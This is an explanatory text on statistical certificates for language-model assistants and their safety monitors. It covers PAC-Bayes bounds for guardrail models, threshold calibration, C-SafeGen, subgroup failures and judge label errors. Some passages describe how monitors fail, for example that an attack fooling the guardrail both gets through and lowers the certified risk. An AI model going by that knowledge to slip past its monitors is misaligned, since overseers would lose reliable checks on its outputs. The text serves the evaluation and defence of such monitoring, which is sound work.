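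## How tight are the guarantees computed for current language models and their monitors?

A company that handles a million conversations a day can't have people read every reply. It can instead run a monitor, usually a language model, that labels each reply safe or unsafe before the customer sees it. The monitor also makes mistakes, and a separate guarantee can bound its error rate.

A company can compute a certificate for an assistant or a monitor in three main ways. All three need labelled examples drawn at random from D. They differ in what the company must fix before it looks at those examples, and in what it gives up.

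| Route | Fixed before seeing the examples | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out bound | The finished model | Labelled examples that can't be used for training |
| PAC-Bayes or compression bound | A prior over possible models | The trained model must have a short description |
| Threshold calibration | The model, its scores and the possible thresholds | Labelled examples, plus replies blocked or withheld |

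### PAC-Bayes bounds

The Occam bound gives each model a share of δ. PAC-Bayes theory extends it to probability distributions over models. Someone fixes a prior P over models before seeing the data. Training then produces a posterior Q, another distribution over models, which may depend on the data in any way. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n independent examples, for every posterior Q at once,

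kl(empirical risk of Q ‖ population risk of Q) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + log((2 + √(2n))/δ)) / n.

The risk of Q is the average risk of a model drawn at random from Q. The function on the left measures the gap between two error rates:

kl(q‖p) = q·log(q/p) + (1 − q)·log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The divergence between the two rates is zero when they are equal and grows as they move apart. The certificate is the largest population risk that satisfies the inequality. The term KL(Q‖P) is the average of log(Q(h)/P(h)) over models h drawn from Q. It is zero if training leaves the prior unchanged, and large if Q concentrates on models that have low probability under P.

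A spread-out posterior can make this penalty much smaller because training doesn't have to pin down every weight exactly. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy used PAC-Bayes to compute non-vacuous bounds for neural networks with many more parameters than training examples. Their networks were stochastic, meaning their weights were drawn at random.

A bound on the average risk over Q doesn't cover a single model drawn from Q. If half of Q's models never err and the other half err on 20% of inputs, the average risk is 10%. But a company that deploys one model drawn from Q has a 50% chance of getting one that errs on 20% of inputs. To use the bound as stated, the company would have to draw a new model for every input.

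Lamb and colleagues avoid this with a point-mass posterior Q, which puts all its probability on h, the one model the company will deploy. The average risk over Q is then the risk of h itself, and KL(Q‖P) becomes log 1/P(h), the same penalty as in the Occam bound. They note that a spread-out posterior might give a tighter certificate, but estimating its risk requires repeated sampling, and using it would slow the monitor.

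### Certificates for five guardrail models

Lamb and colleagues fine-tuned each of five guardrail models, which are language models trained to act as monitors, on four safety benchmarks. They computed each model's certificate at 95% confidence from the same examples used for fine-tuning. The models were two sizes of Llama Guard 3 and three of Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is the usual way to fine-tune a language model with little compute. It freezes the original weights and trains a pair of thin matrices, called an adaptor, for each weight matrix. Lamb and colleagues compared LoRA with several smaller adaptors, including their own LoRA-GT, which trains between one and four numbers per layer. After training, they rounded each adaptor's trained numbers to a few bits each and compressed the result.

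The table gives the range across the five models. A judge that guessed at random would have an error rate of 50%.

| Benchmark | Training examples | LoRA test error | LoRA-GT test error | LoRA-GT certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 8.7–11.2% | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 8.0–11.6% | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 10.6–11.8% | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% |
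| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.0–14.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

The LoRA certificates were vacuous for every model on every benchmark, even though LoRA had the lowest test errors. On BeaverTails, the LoRA-GT monitors had test error rates 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than the LoRA monitors, but the LoRA-GT certificates were close to the actual error rates.

Lamb and colleagues also certified the Brier risk, the average squared difference between the monitor's predicted probability and the true label (0 or 1). On BeaverTails, the LoRA-GT certificates ranged from 0.129 to 0.160. On Egida, they ranged from 0.307 to 0.337, which is worse than the 0.25 a monitor would get by always predicting 0.5.

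Compression bounds for next-token prediction can be only slightly better than random guessing. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a bound of 14.84 bits for GPT-2 Small, a small model from 2019, against 15.62 bits for random guessing.

### Bits per training example

The LoRA certificates fail because the adaptors are too long to describe. If a model has a k-bit description and makes no errors on its n training examples, the PAC-Bayes bound (leaving out the small terms for confidence and coding) simplifies to

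population risk ≤ 1 − 2^(−k/n).

At one bit per example, the error bound is 50%, no better than guessing, because a model with that many bits can memorise every yes-or-no label. On BeaverTails, the shortest LoRA description takes about 0.8 million bits, or 2.7 bits per example. Even with no training errors, the error bound would be about 85%.

LoRA-GT can take far fewer bits. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard has 32 layers, so storing one two-bit number per layer takes 64 bits. Converting these rounded numbers back to real values also requires a scale. Earlier versions stored a 16-bit scale for each layer, for a total of 576 bits, but LoRA-GT uses one scale for the whole model, for a total of 80. If such a monitor errs on 15% of its training examples, the full formula bounds its error rate on new examples at about a third with Egida's 792 training examples and about 16% with BeaverTails'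 300,567.

Rounding more coarsely shortens the description but can make the monitor less accurate. Rounding LoRA-GT's numbers to two bits added an average of 6.5 percentage points to the error on the training examples, while rounding to four bits added 0.4. The two-bit versions still had better certificates on average on the two small benchmarks, because each bit of description adds more to the error bound when there are fewer training examples. The four-bit versions did better on the two large benchmarks.

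The billions of weights in the original guardrail model are part of the prior, so they add nothing to the description. This is valid only if the weights don't depend on the examples used to compute the certificate. Lamb and colleagues say they are not aware that the benchmarks were in the models' training data. But the benchmarks are public, so a company relying on such a certificate would want stronger evidence, such as a certificate computed on examples collected after the guardrail model's release.

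A company can also make a monitor by giving a general-purpose model a prompt. The prompt adds bits only if it was tuned on the examples. When there are few examples, a prior that treats all prompts alike can make the bound vacuous, so *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* uses more informative priors.

### Held-out bounds for the same monitors

The published test results are enough to work out held-out bounds for the LoRA monitors. The test sets range from 196 examples for Egida to 33,396 for BeaverTails. Lamb and colleagues report the LoRA setting with the lowest test error out of six, so δ has to be divided by six to account for that choice. The exact binomial calculation then gives these bounds at 95% confidence:

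- 15–18% on Egida;
- 12–16% on OpenAI Moderation;
- 12–14% on Aegis;
- 14–15% on BeaverTails.

These are all lower than the best LoRA-GT certificate on the same benchmark, so the monitors with vacuous PAC-Bayes certificates get the best guarantees once someone tests them on new examples.

The comparison favours held-out bounds in one way, because their test examples were additional to the training set. In an appendix, Lamb and colleagues remove this advantage by taking the held-out examples from the training data. When they held out very few examples, the PAC-Bayes certificate was up to 27 percentage points tighter. The held-out bound became tighter when they held out about 10% of the data on the two small benchmarks (roughly 80 examples for Egida and 130 for OpenAI Moderation) and about 1% on Aegis (290 examples). On BeaverTails, the two bounds stayed within three percentage points of each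 other.

PAC-Bayes is therefore most useful when a company has only a few hundred labelled examples and can't set aside even 80 of them. Lamb and colleagues also value it for helping to explain why a monitor works on new examples. A held-out bound can't do this because it depends only on the test errors and the number of tests. The PAC-Bayes results suggest that a capable guardrail model needs only a small adjustment to follow a new safety policy.

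A tighter certificate doesn't always mean a better monitor. For the smaller Llama Guard on Egida, choosing the LoRA-GT setting with the best certificate gave a bound of 39.4% and a test error of 20.4%. Choosing by performance on held-out examples gave a much looser bound, 56.8%, but a lower test error, 16.8%.

### From monitor errors to delivered harm

Suppose the company has a monitor with a certified error rate of at most 16.9%, the best result on BeaverTails. A leak reaches a customer only if the monitor misses it. Every missed leak is a monitor error, so the certificate guarantees that leaks reach customers in at most 16.9% of conversations.

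However, delivered leaks also can't be more common than leaks in the first place. In general,

share of replies that are harmful and missed ≤ the smaller of the monitor's error rate and the assistant's harm rate.

The assistant's 3,000 clean conversations already limited its leak rate to 0.1% without any monitor, so the 16.9% adds nothing. Even when a monitor's error rate is bounded, most of its errors could be harmful replies that it approved. If 2% of an assistant's replies are harmful, a monitor that approves everything has an error rate of 2% and stops none of the harmful replies.

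The certificate is more useful when harm is common. If an attack makes half of the replies harmful, a monitor that errs on at most 16.9% of the attacked conversations misses harmful replies in at most 16.9% of them. But the company would have to certify the monitor on conversations with that attack. The 16.9% bound applies only to replies from Alpaca-7B, the small open model behind the BeaverTails data.

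To limit delivered leaks, the company can test the assistant and monitor as one system, without a separate certificate for the monitor. Each conversation has a loss of 1 if a leak gets past the monitor and 0 otherwise. If no leak gets past in 3,000 random conversations, the company can be 95% confident that leaks are delivered in at most 0.1% of conversations, however many false alarms the monitor raises.

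### Choosing a threshold

Many monitors score how suspicious each reply is, and the company has to choose the threshold score at which the monitor blocks a reply. A lower threshold stops more leaks but blocks more harmless replies. Learn then Test and conformal risk control are methods for choosing a threshold with a guarantee.

Suppose the assistant leaks in more than 0.5% of conversations, and the company wants to reduce delivered leaks to 0.5%. It labels 3,000 random conversations and works out how many leaks would get past the monitor at each threshold.

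Learn then Test starts from the hypothesis, for each threshold separately, that leaks are delivered in more than 0.5% of conversations. The company rejects that hypothesis and certifies the threshold if a count of delivered leaks as low as the one observed would be very unlikely at such a rate. At 95% confidence, the company can certify a threshold that lets through at most eight leaks in 3,000 conversations.

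Testing many thresholds would normally require dividing δ among them. The company can avoid this by testing them in an order fixed in advance, from strictest to most permissive, and stopping at the first failure. It can then certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the list passes, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. The leak rate doesn't have to rise steadily along the list, so the method also works for settings that affect the leak rate less predictably than a threshold does.

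Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee in return for a more permissive threshold. It requires a loss that can only rise or only fall as the threshold moves. As Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, set it out, the company picks the most permissive threshold that satisfies

(n/(n + 1)) × empirical risk + 1/(n + 1) ≤ target.

For 3,000 conversations and a target of 0.5%, this allows 14 leaks instead of eight. The guarantee then holds on average over calibration samples, like marginal coverage in conformal prediction. If the scores have no ties, the chosen threshold lets through more than 0.5% in about 47% of calibration samples. A company that calibrates only once would do better with the stricter limit of eight.

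Schirmer and colleagues used both versions to limit the false-alarm rate, the share of safe conversations that the monitor flags. The rate stayed within its limit in all the experiments, but the share of harmful conversations that the monitors caught depended heavily on the scores. Monitors using scores from a model trained to detect harm token by token caught nearly all of the harmful conversations. Those using Llama Guard on conversations from human attackers always missed more than a fifth. In a test on maths problems, a dedicated checking model caught over 90% of wrong answers at a false-alarm limit of around 30%, while scores based on the main model's own token probabilities caught about half.

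Schirmer and colleagues also describe how to limit missed detections instead. If the monitor's scores are poor, it can meet that limit only by raising more false alarms, and if they are useless, it would have to flag nearly everything.

### How much a system has to withhold

A company can also lower the error rate by having the assistant decline to answer when it is unsure. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, works out the least it would have to decline. Suppose the assistant gets a share μ of answers wrong, and the company wants at most a share α of the answers it gives to be wrong. In the best case, every answer it withholds would have been wrong. If it withholds a share a, the error rate among the rest is then (μ − a)/(1 − a). This is at most α only if

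a ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

A model with 72 billion parameters had an error rate of 24% when picking out names in news text. To get down to 10%, it would have to withhold at least 15.6% of its answers. A model with 3 billion parameters had an error rate of 42% and would have to withhold at least 35.6%. More calibration data can't lower these minimums. In practice the system has to withhold more, because its confidence scores don't identify the wrong answers perfectly.

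Kotte, an independent researcher, tested 716 combinations of six open models, eight datasets, and different scores and error targets, at 90% confidence. At the stricter targets, Hoeffding's inequality certified 51 of them, a bound that uses the observed variance certified 72, and a test based on betting certified 80. In the betting test, an imaginary gambler bets that the error rate is below the target. If the error rate is at or above the target, the gambler has at most a 10% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by ten, so reaching that sum counts as evidence that the target is met.

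Even with a target of 40% error, which is too high for most uses, only 28% of combinations received certificates on picking out names, 13% on question answering and 19% on classification. When Kotte calibrated on one dataset and tested on another where the model's error was above the target, the certified limit was exceeded in 14 of 16 transfers.

Some conformal methods remove only the doubtful claims from an answer. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) points out that these methods rely on an imperfect score for each claim. They also often have a language model rewrite the remaining text so that it reads smoothly, which can reintroduce fabricated claims.

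### C-SafeGen

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2025) certifies a procedure that rewrites replies instead of withholding them. A guardrail model checks each claim as the language model finishes writing it. The procedure deletes any claim the guardrail flags, and the language model tries again. If the language model keeps getting stuck, the procedure randomly disturbs the model's internal state to push it towards a different continuation. Settings such as the guardrail's strictness make up a configuration.

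One of the paper's two safety theorems gives a certificate for a single configuration. The company runs the configuration on a random set of prompts, averages the risk scores, and takes the smaller of two standard upper bounds, one based on the kl function above and one on the binomial distribution. As printed, the theorem seems to bound the risk of an individual reply with 95% probability (for a δ of 5%), but the proof bounds only the average risk over replies, so some replies can have a much higher risk.

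The other theorem certifies a list of configurations, using the same approach as Learn then Test. This approach tests each candidate configuration against a target risk and divides δ among the tests. With probability at least 1 − δ, every configuration that passes has an average risk below the target, so the company can choose whichever of them it prefers.

Both theorems define a reply's risk as the probability that the guardrail model assigns to it being unsafe. If a reply leaks a customer's address and the guardrail gives it a 2% chance of being unsafe, its risk is 0.02. The procedure also uses the guardrail to decide which claims to delete, so an attack that fools the guardrail both gets through and lowers the measured risk. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends heavily on the guardrail's quality.

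The tests used two Llama 3.1 models and two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, with added text designed to break the models' safety training. The procedure's measured risks and its bounds on risk were both lower than those of five other ways of generating replies. When the target was 0.10, every certified configuration tested stayed below it. The procedure took about seven seconds per reply, or under five with stored intermediate results. Generating ten replies and keeping the safest took more than 40 seconds and gave a higher risk.

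Running time is the only drawback reported for the procedure. An assistant that refused every request would probably have a risk near zero, so a low bound on risk is hard to interpret without knowing how often the procedure refuses or how helpful its replies are. The experiments used only harmful requests, so they can't show how the procedure handles requests from ordinary customers.

According to a third theorem, which is more relevant to quality, the procedure without the random disturbances produces acceptable replies in the same proportions as the original model if a flagged beginning always leads to a flagged reply. This is not true in general, because the procedure rewrites only the latest claim. Suppose the model opens with claim A or claim B equally often, and the guardrail accepts both openings but then accepts every continuation of A and only 1% of the continuations of B. About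 99% of the original model's acceptable replies start with A. The procedure keeps rewriting the continuation of B until one passes, so half of its replies start with B. The third theorem therefore can't be used to show that the procedure leaves the assistant's acceptable replies unchanged, but the two safety theorems don't depend on it.

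## Can the failures fall on a few groups of users or inputs?

A certificate bounds the average failure rate over D, and that average can be low even if one group of customers has a very high rate. Suppose a group accounts for a share w of all conversations, and the assistant leaks in a share r of the group's conversations. Those leaks make up w × r of all conversations, so w × r can't be more than the overall failure rate. If the overall rate is at most ε, then

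failure rate in the group ≤ ε/w.

The 3,000 clean conversations put an upper limit of 0.1% on the assistant's overall leak rate. All the leaks could fall in one group, so the limit is 2% for a group with 5% of conversations, 10% for a group with 1%, and 100% for a group with 0.1%. The assistant could therefore leak in every conversation with that smallest group, which would mean 1,000 leaks a day if it has a million conversations a day.

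Nobody can improve this limit without more information, because all the failures might fall in that group. But it applies to every group at once, including groups nobody has thought of. The company doesn't have to divide δ among them, because if the overall certificate is true, each group's limit follows from it by arithmetic.

A group can also consist of outputs with the same correct label. Suppose a judge has a certified error rate of at most 17%, and 10% of the outputs it checks are harmful. Then ε/w is 170%, so the guarantee doesn't limit the error rate on harmful outputs. The judge could approve every harmful output, wrongly flag 7.8% of the safe ones, and still have an error rate of 17%.

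To put an upper bound on the share of harmful outputs that the judge misses, the company has to test the judge on harmful outputs. If the judge catches all of 59 randomly drawn harmful outputs, its miss rate is at most 5%, at 95% confidence. To find 59, the company would have to label about 590 random outputs if one in ten were harmful, and about 59,000 if one in 1,000 were.

### Gender Shades and hidden stratification

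Real systems do concentrate their errors in this way. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that classify the person in a photograph as male or female. The photographs showed 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and 21.3% of them were darker-skinned women. The last column of the table gives the highest error rate possible for darker-skinned women, which is the program's overall error rate divided by 0.213.

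| Program | Overall error | Lighter-skinned men | Darker-skinned women | Highest possible for darker-skinned women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.0% | 20.8% | 30% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 0.8% | 34.5% | 47% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 0.3% | 34.7% | 57% |

Darker-skinned women accounted for more than 60% of each program's errors. Among the South African members, Buolamwini and Gebru found that all of the errors made by Microsoft's program were on darker-skinned women, who made up 35.2% of that subset. The program's error rate on these women was 23.8%, so its overall rate on the subset works out at 8.4%. The inequality holds with equality here because the program made no errors on anyone else in the subset.

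Looking at one attribute at a time hides part of the gap. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for women and 12.9% for darker-skinned people, but 20.8% for darker-skinned women.

Buolamwini and Gebru knew which groups they wanted to compare, but a model can also fail more often on groups that a dataset's labels don't record. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. One program detected 98.1% of hip fractures overall but only 90.0% of subtle ones. The test set had just 38 subtle fractures, so the Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of them the program misses runs from about 3% to 25%.

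Their most worrying case was a program that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. It scored 0.87, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking of patients gives 1. A radiologist who reviewed the errors noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. The program scored 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. The program did worse on untreated patients, whose lives may be at risk.

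*Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes the same difficulty, noting that clinically relevant failures don't always match the patient data developers have. All of these systems classify images, so their error rates can't be used to estimate how unevenly a language model fails. The company would have to measure its own assistant's error rates by language, dialect and type of customer.

### Why no certificate can cover every input

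The company might want to make a promise about each prompt instead of an average over prompts. It would need a method that gives an upper bound on the leak rate for every possible prompt and is right 95% of the time for any assistant and any D. Such a method can exist, but its bounds are useless.

To see why, suppose the method usually gives a bound of 1% for some prompt that occurs once in a billion conversations. A second assistant could always leak on this prompt and otherwise behave like the first. As with the hidden 20-character code, a sample of 3,000 conversations will almost certainly not distinguish the two, so both usually get a bound of 1%, which is wrong for the second. So a method that is right 95% of the time for both assistants must give this prompt a bound of 100% in about 95% of samples, even for the first assistant. The same argument applies to every other rare prompt.

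*Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) proves a similar result for sets of predicted answers, such as those from conformal prediction. In the refund example, the company would want a margin that is right 90% of the time for each individual refund. The proof takes one refund and a range of similar refunds so narrow that the sample probably contains none of them. It then constructs a second distribution that differs only in this range, where a refund is equally likely to take any time up to a million days. Under the second distribution, a set of answers that is right 90% of the time must cover at least 900,000 days. The method must usually give a set that large under the first distribution too, because the samples look the same under both. The million could be replaced by any larger number, so no finite margin is enough.

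Vovk extends the result to classification, where each possible label, even an implausible one, must appear in the prediction set at least 90% of the time. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists related impossibility results for the average outcome at each input. When the outcome is a 0-or-1 loss, this average is the failure rate on that input.

The company can get around these results in two ways. If many customers send exactly the same prompt, it can test that prompt separately. Otherwise it has to assume something about D, for example that similar inputs have similar outcomes. Lei and Wasserman show that, under assumptions of this kind, coverage at each input approaches the target as the sample grows.

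One compromise is to cover every group above a certain size. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients on average but never for patients under 25. To prevent this, the doctor might want 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude solution, based on the ε/w inequality, is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall, but this makes the predictions much less precise. Barber and colleagues prove that, if no two patients are exactly alike, no method can do essentially better without assumptions about the distribution. A useful guarantee therefore has to cover a limited list of groups.

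Another option is to limit how many inputs have poor coverage, without identifying them. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) does this with Markov's inequality. If average coverage is 95%, then at least 90% of inputs have coverage of 50% or more. For a claim about 95% of inputs, the guaranteed coverage falls to zero. Colombo also derives a tighter bound from the variance of coverage across inputs. With the variances he estimated on four datasets, the bound for 90% of inputs would rise from 50% to between about 58% and 70%. This calculation treats the estimates as exact, but a rigorous version needs a limit on the estimation error at every input, which again requires assumptions about the distribution.

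### Certificates for named groups

Suppose the company lists 50 groups and wants to certify a leak rate of at most 0.1% for each, with 95% confidence that all 50 certificates hold. Dividing the remaining 5% equally gives each group a δ of 0.1%, so each group needs about 6,900 conversations without a leak, or about 345,000 in total.

As with a list of behaviours, the company can use the full δ of 5% for each group if it deploys the assistant only when testing finds no failures in any of the 50 groups. It then needs about 3,000 conversations per group, or 150,000 in all.

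If the 50 groups are equally large, the ε/w inequality gives the same result from the same number of tests. If 150,000 random conversations contain no leaks, the overall leak rate is at most 0.002%, so the rate in any group with at least 2% of conversations is at most 0.1%, even if nobody has named the group.

Testing a named group separately saves more checking when the group is small. For a group with 0.1% of conversations, the inequality means the overall failure limit must be one in a million, which requires 3 million checked conversations without a failure. If the company can recognise the group's conversations, it needs to check only about 3,000 of them, though at a million conversations a day it still has to wait about three days for that many to arrive.

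Testing each group separately also helps when failures are common. If a monitor makes mistakes in 10% of conversations, it could be wrong in every conversation from a group that makes up 10% or less of the total. With about 1,400 labelled conversations from each of 50 groups, or about 69,000 in all, Hoeffding's inequality limits each group's error rate to at most five percentage points above its observed rate.

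Vovk describes the equivalent problem in conformal prediction, using the example of a predictor that is wrong for 10% of men and 0% of women. If there are equally many men and women, its overall error rate is 5%, which is accurate for neither group. The remedy is to compare each new case only with calibration cases from the same category. For 90% coverage, each category needs at least nine calibration cases. With fewer, the method can guarantee that coverage only by making the margin infinite.

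Training methods such as GroupDRO are designed to reduce the loss in the worst group on a list, but they don't certify the result.

### Searching through overlapping groups

Even a long list of groups can miss a pattern. Suppose half of customers are new, half write in Spanish and the rest in English, and the two attributes are unrelated. The assistant leaks in 2% of conversations with new customers who write in Spanish, in 2% of those with existing customers who write in English, and never with other customers. New customers, existing customers, Spanish speakers and English speakers then each have a leak rate of 1%, so the four groups look equally safe.

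*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) studies how to audit a large family of overlapping groups for such patterns. Its definition of subgroup fairness multiplies a group's share of the population by the gap between the group's rate and the overall rate, and the product may not exceed a limit γ. The gap in a group with share w can therefore be as large as γ/w, so small groups again get weak protection.

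The amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of groups. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, the company can form about 3.5 billion groups by requiring "yes", requiring "no" or ignoring each attribute. By the union bound, estimating the monitor's error rate to within the same five percentage points takes about 5,000 labelled conversations per group, compared with 1,400 for 50 groups. The groups overlap, so one conversation counts towards many of them, and about 100,000 random conversations would be enough for all the groups that make up at least 5% of conversations.

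Finding the worst group among billions is harder. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* proves that this is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule that predicts labels slightly better than chance whenever the class contains one. The two problems are related because membership in a group with unusually many errors can be used to predict errors. No known algorithm finds the worst group efficiently in every case, although *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) notes that standard machine-learning heuristics make the problem manageable in practice.

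If a heuristic search finds a suspicious group, the company can check it on a fresh sample. If the search finds nothing, it may still have missed a bad group. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* also describes evidence that such groups are common. Several standard fairness methods often make a classifier fair for each attribute separately but leave substantial gaps between groups defined by combinations of attributes.

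### Conformal guarantees for a chosen class of groups

Conformal prediction can also cover overlapping groups. Barber and colleagues compute a margin for each sufficiently large group, then give each refund the widest margin among the groups it belongs to. This always achieves the target coverage, but the margins may be very wide if the class of groups is too rich.

They measure richness by the VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases that the groups can divide in every possible way. If a class has a VC dimension greater than about twice the sample size, the method can do no better than the crude solution of raising overall coverage. For groups with a share of at least w and n calibration cases, the margins are close to the best possible of their kind if the VC dimension is well below

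w × n / (log n)².

With 100,000 cases and groups of at least 1%, this is about 7.5, ignoring an unspecified constant. Even a simple class can exceed that. For example, if a cutoff on a weighted sum of ten numerical attributes defines each group, the VC dimension is 11.

*Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) starts from a class of functions f that assign a weight to each input. For 90% coverage, it requires that

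the average of f(input) × (coverage − 0.9) = 0

for every f in the class, where coverage is 1 if the prediction set contains the right answer and 0 otherwise. If f is 1 inside a group and 0 outside, this means 90% coverage in that group. Other choices of f give more weight to certain inputs, so the guarantee also holds if those inputs become more common in the way that f describes.

The method fits a margin with one adjustable number per group. With 50 groups, this flexibility can raise a group's coverage above the target by about 50 divided by its number of calibration cases, which is half a percentage point for a group with 10,000 cases and five points for one with 1,000. As in ordinary conformal prediction, the guarantee holds on average over calibration samples.

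*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends such guarantees to overlapping groups that depend on both the input and the correct label. For a judge, one such group would be harmful replies in Spanish.

### Multicalibration

Multicalibration applies to predicted probabilities. Suppose a monitor gives each conversation a probability of containing a leak. It is calibrated if, among conversations that it rates at 20%, about 20% really contain one. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) asks for this within every group in a chosen collection. In simplified form, for every group S and every predicted value v, the condition is

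|share of failures among members of S rated v − v| ≤ α.

The paper proves that a suitable predictor exists for any collection of large groups, even if the groups overlap. The predictor needs to be only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups.

One way to calibrate predictions within each group is to find a group and a predicted value where the predictions are, on average, too high or too low by more than α, correct them, and repeat. If those cases make up a share s of the total, each correction lowers the average squared error by at least s × α². The squared error can't fall below zero, so the process must stop. If s is always at least 1% and α is five percentage points, it takes at most 40,000 corrections.

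Checking a finished monitor across 50 groups and ten predicted values means checking 500 combinations. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2,000 fresh labelled cases for each. This is practical for common combinations, but collecting that many cases of a combination that makes up 0.1% of conversations would take about 2 million random conversations.

Multicalibration doesn't limit how often the assistant fails. A multicalibrated monitor might correctly assign a 30% leak probability to one group's conversations, and the company would then know where the problem is but still have to fix it. An α of five percentage points is also far too coarse for a leak rate around 0.1%. Reducing α to 0.1 percentage points would require about 5 million cases per combination under Hoeffding's inequality, though inequalities designed for rare events would require fewer.

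### Groups that nobody listed, and groups too small to sample

All these remedies except the ε/w inequality need someone to choose the groups or the attributes that define them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding groups that the labels leave out, and each can miss some. Experts can list subclasses more fully in advance, but they may omit an important one. A reviewer can look for patterns in the errors, as the radiologist did with chest drains, but may not recognise a pattern or may see too few examples of it.

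The third way is to cluster the cases with an algorithm and look for clusters with many errors. This worked well for collapsed lungs, where only 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. On a dataset of bone and joint X-rays, however, the clusters hardly separated the known subclasses. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests a possible reason. Clustering usually relies on a network's internal activity, but training makes the network filter out details that seem irrelevant to its task. If one of those details distinguishes the group on which the network fails, the clusters may not separate that group from the rest.

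A group can also be too small to show up in a random sample. If a group accounts for one conversation in 10,000, a random sample of 3,000 has a 74% chance of including none of its conversations. The assistant could leak in every conversation with that group, about 100 of every million a day, and the 0.1% certificate would still be true. Using the inequality to limit the group's leak rate to 10% would take about 300,000 random conversations without a leak. The smallest group is a single customer. If a customer contacts the company ten times a year, a year without a leak only limits that customer's leak rate to 26%, even if the ten conversations are independent.

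## What if the failures are mislabelled?

Every certificate so far treats the labels as correct. In practice, a judge (a model or a person) decides whether each output is a failure, and judges make mistakes. If the judge misses a leak, the conversation counts as clean. The theorem therefore bounds how often the judge flags a conversation, and the assistant may leak more often than that. Proofs usually assume that the judge is always right. Lamb and colleagues, for example, assume a function that gives the true label for every response, and Nazeri and colleagues assume an oracle that recognises every harmful reply.

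Suppose the labels are wrong on a share η of the conversations in D. The true and measured failure rates can differ only because of those conversations, so

true failure rate ≤ measured failure rate + η.

If the company knows only that its labels are wrong at most 1% of the time, 3,000 conversations without a flag support a bound of 1.1% instead of 0.1%. Three million would still leave the bound just above 1%. A better analysis of the same labels can't bring it below 1%, because if an assistant leaks in 1% of conversations and the judge misses exactly those, the labels are the same as when a perfect judge checks an assistant that never leaks.

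The same applies to a monitor's certificate. The best certificate on BeaverTails put an upper bound of 16.9% on the monitor's error rate, measured against the benchmark's own labels. If 5% of those labels are wrong, the true error rate could be as high as 21.9%.

### Misses and false alarms

That worst case treats every labelling error as a missed leak. The company can get a better bound if it knows the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of real leaks that the judge flags. Suppose this is 60%. If the assistant leaks at rate p, the judge flags at least 0.6 × p of conversations, since false alarms can only add flags. With no flags in 3,000 conversations, the flag rate is at most 0.1%, so

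p ≤ 0.1% / 0.6 ≈ 0.17%.

To certify 0.1% with this judge, the company needs about 5,000 conversations without a flag.

The 60% is an average over different kinds of leak. The judge might catch every reply that quotes another customer's email address and miss every reply that paraphrases the details of that customer's order. If 60% of leaks are quotations, the bound of 0.17% is correct for all leaks together. But an assistant that leaked only by paraphrase could leak in half of its conversations and still get a clean record every time, so a clean record gives no bound on a kind of failure that the judge never catches.

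False alarms make real leaks hard to detect. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe conversations and the assistant leaks in 0.1% of all conversations, a sample of 3,000 will contain about 30 false alarms and two correctly flagged leaks. Only about one flag in 18 is a real leak. The number of false alarms typically varies by about five from sample to sample, so two extra flags don't stand out. Even if the company knew the false-alarm rate exactly, it would need about 77,000 conversations to have an even chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that the assistant leaks at all.

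One remedy is to have an expert read the flagged conversations. If all of them are safe, the sample contains no confirmed leak and the bound of 0.17% applies again. The expert has to read only about 30 conversations instead of 3,000, but won't find the leaks that the judge missed.

### Correcting the flag rate

For more common failures, the company can correct the flag rate with arithmetic. Let s be the judge's sensitivity and c its specificity, the share of safe conversations that it leaves unflagged. Flags come from caught failures and false alarms, so

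flag rate = s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p).

Solving for p gives

p = (flag rate + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges. The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose flags are unrelated to the truth.

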